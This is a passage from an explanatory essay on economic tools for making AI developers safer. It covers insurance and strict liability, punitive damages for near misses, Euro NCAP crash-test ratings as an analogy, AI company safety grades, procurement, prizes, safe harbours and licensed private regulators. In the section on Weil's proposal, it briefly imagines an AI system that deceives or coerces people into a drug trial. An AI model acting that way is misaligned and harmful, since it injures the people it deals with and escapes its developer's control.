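Now suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover. The insurer thinks the chance of an accident is 4%, ten times the managers' figure, and charges double the expected loss because it is so unsure of its estimate. The premium is 8% of $2 billion, or $160 million. With the safeguard, the insurer's estimate falls to 3% and the premium to $120 million. The safeguard costs $30 million and saves $40 million in premiums, so the company adds it.

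The policy replaces the managers' estimate of the risk with the insurer's. The safeguard, which costs $30 million, is well worth having if the insurer is right that it prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, but not if the managers are right that it prevents only $5 million. Trout expects insurers to judge the risk better because start-up founders tend to be overconfident and because insurers do not care which AI company wins the race. The second reason is stronger, since insurers have no special knowledge of AI.

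The premium must also be lower if the company installs the safeguard. If the insurer charged $160 million either way, insurance would make the company less careful than before. The company would bear only $3 billion of the loss itself, so by the managers' estimate the safeguard would save it $3 million instead of $5 million.

The proposal does not depend on AI companies being too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Trout thought in 2025 that a $20 billion claim might bankrupt some start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, but Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares. Its managers still have to keep up with rivals, and an insurance premium might make them take more notice of a danger they could easily put off dealing with.

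### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Trout argues that they have managed with little data before, as with nuclear power, by studying how an accident could happen. They can also require particular precautions instead of adjusting the premium, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use a second login step. When insurers cannot judge how careful a company is, they can still charge more for larger operations, which at least discourages reckless growth.

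This reply is only partly convincing, because insurers do reasonably well with dangers they know about but cannot measure precisely, and badly with dangers they have not thought of. The attacks of September 2001 and the closure of businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic both surprised them. AI companies struggle to say whether a model has crossed their own danger thresholds, and they employ most of the people qualified to judge. A mutual insurer could borrow those people, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) borrows engineers from utilities. But when INPO was founded in 1979, utilities mostly served separate areas, while an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see a direct competitor's secrets.

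The losses could also exceed what any insurer can pay. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction. The hope is that precautions against lesser catastrophes will also prevent the greatest ones, and sometimes they will. But an insurer that owes at most $2 billion saves nothing when a safeguard reduces a $500 billion disaster to a $5 billion one, so it has no reason to reward that safeguard. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government charge companies for the part of the risk that private insurers cannot cover.

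A mutual of AI companies would also be much smaller than the nuclear pool. If five companies each paid 6% for $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect $600 million a year and need more than three years of premiums to pay one full claim. NEIL aims to be able to cover two full losses, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, and the AI mutual would need almost seven claim-free years to save that much. The members would have to put in several billion dollars at the start, which the largest of them could afford.

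To keep customers from becoming careless, insurers can make them pay part of every loss, inspect them, or refuse their claims if they broke the policy's conditions. The law professor Gabriel Weil would go further and have the insurance pay only after the company has used up all its own assets. The owners could then lose their whole investment in an accident, but the insurer would have less reason to watch for smaller accidents.

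Competition between insurers could undo much of this. An insurer entering a new market may charge too little and ask few questions, and one that pays for safety research may lose customers to a cheaper competitor. Insurers would then face the same competitive pressure to neglect safety as the AI companies. Trout proposes a single insurer, as nuclear plants have for their compulsory cover. But courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer might prefer low standards across the industry. This is another reason Trout wants strict liability.

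Nuclear plant owners worked together because they feared that an accident at one plant would hurt them all, and the comparison with AI is weakest on this point. Trout expects an AI version of Three Mile Island to damage every developer, which would give them all a reason to police one another. That may be true of a large enough disaster, but after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, Cruise collapsed while Waymo kept growing. AI companies may reasonably expect a rival's accident to bring them customers.

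### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes a way to charge companies for disasters too large to insure. A court cannot make a company pay for a catastrophe that destroys the company or the court, but it can make the company pay for a smaller accident with the same cause. Weil imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting people for a risky drug trial, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill. Their injuries may be modest, but the company has released a system it did not control. Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same fault could have caused.

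The size of the award depends on how many such accidents one would expect for each catastrophe. Suppose a fault has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a small accident that leads to a lawsuit. The expected catastrophic harm is $100 million a year. There are 100 small accidents for every catastrophe, so a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for each small accident. The company would then expect to pay $100 million a year in added damages, the same as the expected catastrophic harm, which gives it a reason to fix the fault before anyone is hurt.

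American courts could not easily do this now. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a requirement Weil would drop, but they also limit the amount. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, but the Supreme Court eventually allowed only $507.5 million. The calculation also requires odds that nobody knows. Mock juries already produce erratic awards for car accidents, and juries in these cases would have to estimate how close a faulty AI system had come to killing millions of people.

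The larger problem is that the proposal would encourage secrecy. When INPO finds a useful lesson at one plant, it shares it with the others without naming the plant. This works because owners lose little by admitting a mistake to one another. A company that faced a $10 billion penalty for a small accident would have a strong incentive to settle quietly and keep the details from its competitors. The proposal also requires a victim who can sue. The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse injured nobody, so FirstEnergy would have paid nothing under Weil's punitive damages.

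## Crash-test stars and other rewards for higher safety

A company whose sales rise when its products prove safe has a reason to make the evidence public, unlike a company facing Weil's punitive damages. A lower insurance premium also rewards safety, but customers never see it. The best-developed public reward is the star rating that the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has given new cars since 1997.

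### One star for the Rover 100

The British, Swedish and Dutch governments founded Euro NCAP together with motoring organisations, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*. Its engineers crash new cars with dummies inside. In the early tests, they drove part of the front of one car into a barrier at 64 km/h and ran a trolley into the side of another at 50 km/h. Sensors in the dummies recorded the forces on the head, chest and legs. The engineers converted these measurements into points and used the points to give a rating of up to four stars.

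Euro NCAP published its first results on 4 February 1997. The top-selling Rover 100 got one star, while the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. In the Rover, the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the car's front pillar (What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*). Sales collapsed, and Rover withdrew the car about six months later, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. The two-star cars stayed on sale. The Rover 100 was an updated version of a car launched in 1980, so it probably had few years left anyway.

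Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass and that no car could ever earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later. Volvo could hardly have designed a new car in that time, so at first the ratings mostly showed which cars were already safe.

The next decade provides better evidence that crash-test stars changed designs. Euro NCAP added a fifth star, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn it. Some people thought a very small car couldn't earn five stars until the Renault Modus did in 2004. By about 2007, according to the European Commission, manufacturers increasingly aimed for five stars with every new model, and some advertised their stars.

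Crash-test stars did much less for people outside the car. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection separately, and by then only one car had earned four stars for it and fewer than 7% had earned three. The Commission expected real improvement only once the law required it. Harm to pedestrians is an external cost, and car buyers mostly think about the people who will sit inside.

In 2009 Euro NCAP combined its scores into one overall rating, and a car now has to reach a minimum score in every area to earn a given number of stars. A manufacturer that wants five stars to impress its customers therefore has to protect pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Suppose five stars require 80% for protecting adults in the car and 60% for protecting pedestrians. A car that scores 95% for adults and 50% for pedestrians misses the fifth star, and raising the adult score further would not change that.

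### Did safety ever fail to sell?

Before Euro NCAP, many people in the car industry believed that safety did not sell, and their favourite example was Ford's 1956 range. Robert McNamara, then a Ford vice-president, had the company advertise stronger door locks, a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash, and optional seat belts and padding. Chevrolet advertised speed and styling and took the lead in sales. Early in 1956 Ford's management told its publicity staff to play down safety.

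Ronan (1979) argues in *Seat Belts*, a report for the US transport department, that the industry drew the wrong lesson. It was a bad year for every carmaker. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, but the industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. About 45% of Ford buyers ordered the padding. Ford said that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, though the report also gives a figure of 11.2%. McNamara told Congress that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly had to make 1,000 a day.

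Much of this evidence comes from Ford, which had reason to present the campaign as a success. The evidence undermines the claim that safety drove customers away, but it does not show that safety won Ford many. Orders for belts also do not show that people wore them. Nash, another carmaker, fitted belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 were in use.

Buyers in 1956 also had no reliable way to identify a safer car or seat belt, even if they were willing to pay for one. Ford's brochures showed crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets, but Ford had chosen the pictures. When the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt that year, two-thirds failed, and a shopper could not have told which by looking.

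### Do the stars predict injuries?

A crash test is useful to buyers only if cars that do well in it also protect people on the road. Researchers cannot check this just by counting deaths in each model, because some models attract reckless drivers. One solution is to study collisions between two cars and compare how well each protected its occupants, since both were in the same crash.

Suppose that in a set of collisions between one model and other cars, people were hurt in both cars 100 times, only in that model 200 times, and only in the other car 300 times. People were hurt in the model in 300 crashes and in the other car in 400, so the risk of injury was 25% lower in the model. Researchers also have to adjust for weight, because a heavy car protects its occupants partly by increasing the danger to people in the lighter one.

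Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, applied this kind of comparison to Swedish crashes. They found that, for severe and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, but they found no significant difference for minor injuries. Lie worked for the Swedish road administration, and Sweden had helped to found Euro NCAP, so the study was not entirely independent.

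Later Swedish data show a similar pattern. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* (2019), Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues compared five-star and two-star cars using data from about 202,000 two-car crashes.

| Injury | Reduction in risk, five stars against two | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal | 22% | 4 |
| Permanent impairment | 42% | 4 |
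| Fatal | 40% | 16 |

About 22% fewer people would have suffered serious or fatal injuries in five-star cars than in two-star cars. An earlier Swedish comparison of the same two groups found a similar reduction, 23%. It also found 68% fewer deaths, but with a margin of 32 points either way, so the size of that benefit is much less certain. In 2010, other researchers found no statistically significant link between the scores and deaths or severe injuries, but their estimates were too imprecise to contradict the Swedish results.

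Euro NCAP's contribution to the improvement is harder to measure. The AA credits it with saving more than 78,000 lives in its first twenty years, but that figure depends on a guess about what carmakers would have done without it. Kullgren and colleagues found that cars had been getting steadily safer since the 1980s, well before the first star ratings. European law also became stricter. The ratings probably sped up an existing trend.

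### The side nobody tested

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced a test in which only a quarter of a car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. Most models did badly at first. Over the next few years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

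The institute then took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). The Toyota RAV4 did worst. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into its cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. Toyota had reinforced the driver's side but not the passenger's.

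Toyota has a partial excuse, because the institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. Many cars carry only a driver. But the same RAV4 did well on both sides in an older test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier. Testers in countries that drive on the left run that older test on what Americans call the passenger's side, while only the institute ran the newer one. Toyota evidently knew how to protect the passenger, and did so in the type of crash that testers checked on that side.

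The institute responded by also testing the passenger's side, and it made a decent result there a condition of its top award for 2018. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). These were different models from the SUVs, so the two sets of results are not a before-and-after comparison. But none of the 13 had the very weak structure that researchers had found in the RAV4.

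### Countries without a test

The same thing happens between countries. Global NCAP, a British charity, crashed a new Nissan NP300 pickup sold in Africa into a used European version. The African truck got no stars for protecting adults, although the European one had four stars, according to Motoring Research's *Crash test highlights vehicle safety ‘double standard’*. In Mexico, Nissan sold a small car with no airbags, the Tsuru. On the eve of a public crash test against a Nissan sold in the United States, the company announced that it would stop making the Tsuru (IIHS's *Crash test*).

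The gap has not closed. Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa* reports that the Hyundai Grand i10 sold in South Africa got zero stars for adult protection. The car had no side airbags and no electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids.

If poorer customers know what they are giving up, a carmaker can fairly argue that they prefer a cheaper car and might otherwise ride a motorcycle. But more than 20,000 South Africans bought the Toyota Starlet with two airbags before Global NCAP published its zero-star result in May 2026. Toyota had already switched to six airbags in September 2025, according to the Automobile Association of South Africa's *Starless Toyota Starlet receives zero stars in SaferCarsForAfrica test*, and the new version later earned four stars. The published score therefore cannot have caused the improvement, though Toyota may have expected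 a test eventually.

### Moving the target

Once nearly every car has five stars, a manufacturer gains nothing by going further. Euro NCAP therefore keeps changing what five stars require. It added tests of rear-end crashes in 2009. In 2020 it started measuring how much damage a large car does to a smaller one, and in 2023 it started giving credit for detecting a child left in the car, according to Auto Express' *What is Euro NCAP*. The Fiat Punto, which earned five stars in 2005, was still on sale in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it no stars.

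Manufacturers have to keep spending to hold the same rating, and buyers have to remember that five stars from 2010 mean less than five stars today. A test that covers more things can also become a worse guide to injuries. For example, a car might earn its last few points with a warning chime that drivers switch off. This is one reason Kullgren and colleagues want researchers to keep checking the ratings against real crashes.

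### Four conditions

Star ratings made European cars safer for the people inside them because four conditions were met. Engineers could measure how well a car protected its occupants. The tester did not belong to the carmakers. Buyers cared about the result because their own safety was at stake. Some insurers and large customers also acted on the score, including company fleets that refuse to buy cars below a certain rating. These fleets can influence manufacturers more than individual families can because they order many cars at once.

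Progress was slower where one of these was missing. In 1956, Ford had some interested buyers but no independent tester. Testers scored cars on pedestrian safety, but few buyers cared, and there was no test for the passenger's side of the RAV4.

Several people have proposed rewards for safer AI developers, and each of the proposals lacks at least one of the four.

| Proposal | Tried for AI? | Main conditions missing |
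|---|---|---|
| Public grades | Yes | A direct measure of danger, buyers who care, large customers who act on the grade |
| Government purchasing rules | Partly, mostly for data security | An agreed measure of safety, and sometimes a buyer who wants it |
| Subsidies and prizes | Yes, mostly for research and finding flaws | Buyers who care, and a measure of how much a company holds back |
| Legal protection for meeting a standard | In a few laws, with narrow scope | A measurable standard and a trusted tester |
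| Licensed private regulators | Not in full | A way to measure what the regulators miss |

### Grading AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, is the closest thing to Euro NCAP for AI. The institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, collects evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven experts then grade each company in six areas, and the institute averages their grades.

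In July 2026 Anthropic came top with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D-s. Elon Musk's xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe that threatens humanity.

These grades mostly describe policies and testing, whereas a crash test measures what happens to a body. A company can raise its grade by publishing a better safety framework even if its models behave as before. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute listed fuller documents among the company's improvements. The experts also choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether the experts agreed on a C+ or were split.

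Trust is also a problem because the institute campaigns on AI policy. One indicator in its index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is the company's record on safety regulation. Both may reflect a company's attitude, but a carmaker's crash-test rating does not depend on whether it opposes a new traffic law. A company with a poor grade can dismiss the index as the view of a campaign group, whereas Rover could not dismiss a test backed by three governments in that way.

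There is also little sign that customers act on the grades. The main victims of a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help would not be the people who use it for homework or code, so those users have about as little reason to check its maker's grade as drivers have to check a car's pedestrian score. Euro NCAP tied the neglected pedestrian score to a score that buyers wanted. Business customers care about reliability, so an AI rating scheme could similarly withhold its top reliability mark from any company with weak protection against catastrophes.

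### Purchasing, prizes and legal protection

Governments, like fleet managers, could use their purchasing power to reward safety by buying only from developers that meet a safety standard. American agencies already require cloud services to pass a security review. But a government's interests as a customer may conflict with safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Other developers could reasonably conclude that restricting how their models are used will lose them government business.

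Subsidies and prizes are easier to introduce. Britain's AI Security Institute funds research into keeping AI systems under human control, and several developers pay outsiders who find flaws in their models. Such funding is useful because a new safeguard can help every company once somebody has paid to invent it. But it is unlikely to slow any company down. In Gan's model of the AI race, a month's delay costs a company 2.75% of the value of its stake. For a stake worth $500 billion, that would be $13.75 billion, so a $10 million prize would cover about half an hour of delay.

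Legal protection could be worth far more. A company that met an approved standard would owe less, or be harder to sue, when something went wrong. A 2025 Texas law offers a limited version of this by giving a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages, equal to all the harm it causes, and the law would halve those damages if the developer met a standard costing $30 million. Complying would save it $50 million in damages, so it complies. Now suppose a further precaution would cost $20 million and prevent $30 million of harm. Without legal protection, the developer would adopt it. With protection, the precaution would save only $15 million in damages, so the developer stops at the standard, much as Toyota stopped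 at the driver's side. Victims also receive less. Such a law makes sense only if the standard is demanding and somebody keeps raising it. Nobody yet has a test for catastrophic AI risk that is good enough to write into such a law.

### Paying inspectors to find faults

Another proposal would create a market in regulation. The government would set targets, license private regulators, and require each AI company to hire one. Competition is supposed to make the regulators better at finding danger. A related Californian bill, SB 813, proposed in 2025 that private bodies certify AI developers and that certified developers gain a defence in some lawsuits.

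Regulators need a financial incentive to be careful. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the effects of different ways of paying them. In the model, paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch fails, because good inspection is expensive and companies behave well when they know their regulator is good. The regulator then finds nothing and earns nothing, so it stops investing in inspection, and the companies go back to taking risks.

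One recommendation is to pay regulators a steady fee and withhold it only when they miss something they should have caught. Suppose good inspection costs $1 million per company. Under a bounty of $5 million per fault, a good regulator whose companies all behave collects no bounties and loses $1 million on each company. Under a steady fee of $2 million per company, it makes $1 million on each. A lazy regulator whose companies take risks loses its fee once the government discovers what it missed.

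The scheme depends on the government discovering dangers that the regulators miss, and in AI it might discover them only after a disaster. The model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. If those companies can choose who inspects them, a regulator has a reason to be lenient, because losing one client might mean losing most of its income.

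### When rewards beat penalties

All of these proposals assume that rewarding careful companies is a good alternative to punishing careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in a model with much the same rules as the online race for £2.

Suppose again that unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If every company skips precautions, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often. But once the chance of disaster passes a third, fewer than two-thirds of those prizes survive, and the companies would all have done better by being safe. An unsafe company still beats a safe one to the whole prize, so companies that copy whoever is most successful drift towards taking risks when the chance of disaster is below about 78%. Incentives are therefore needed when that chance is between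 a third and about 78%.

In the model, companies reward and punish one another. A safe company can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the company that takes it. Penalties usually reduced unsafe development more than rewards did, even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards did better only when the giver lost a lot of speed and the recipient gained much more. In one such case, the giver lost 1.5 times the normal safe speed and the recipient gained 3 times the normal safe speed. Real help seems unlikely to have such a large effect.

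Strong penalties pushed companies towards caution even when the chance of disaster was below a third, which left the group worse off because it gave up speed for little benefit. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

That advice depends on counting only the companies' losses from a disaster, as both this model and Gan's do. If a disaster also did harm to outsiders worth nine times the prize, the risk above which safe development is better for society would fall from 33% to about 3%. Strong penalties would then cause too much caution only when the risk was very small, so uncertainty about the danger would be a much weaker reason to prefer rewards.
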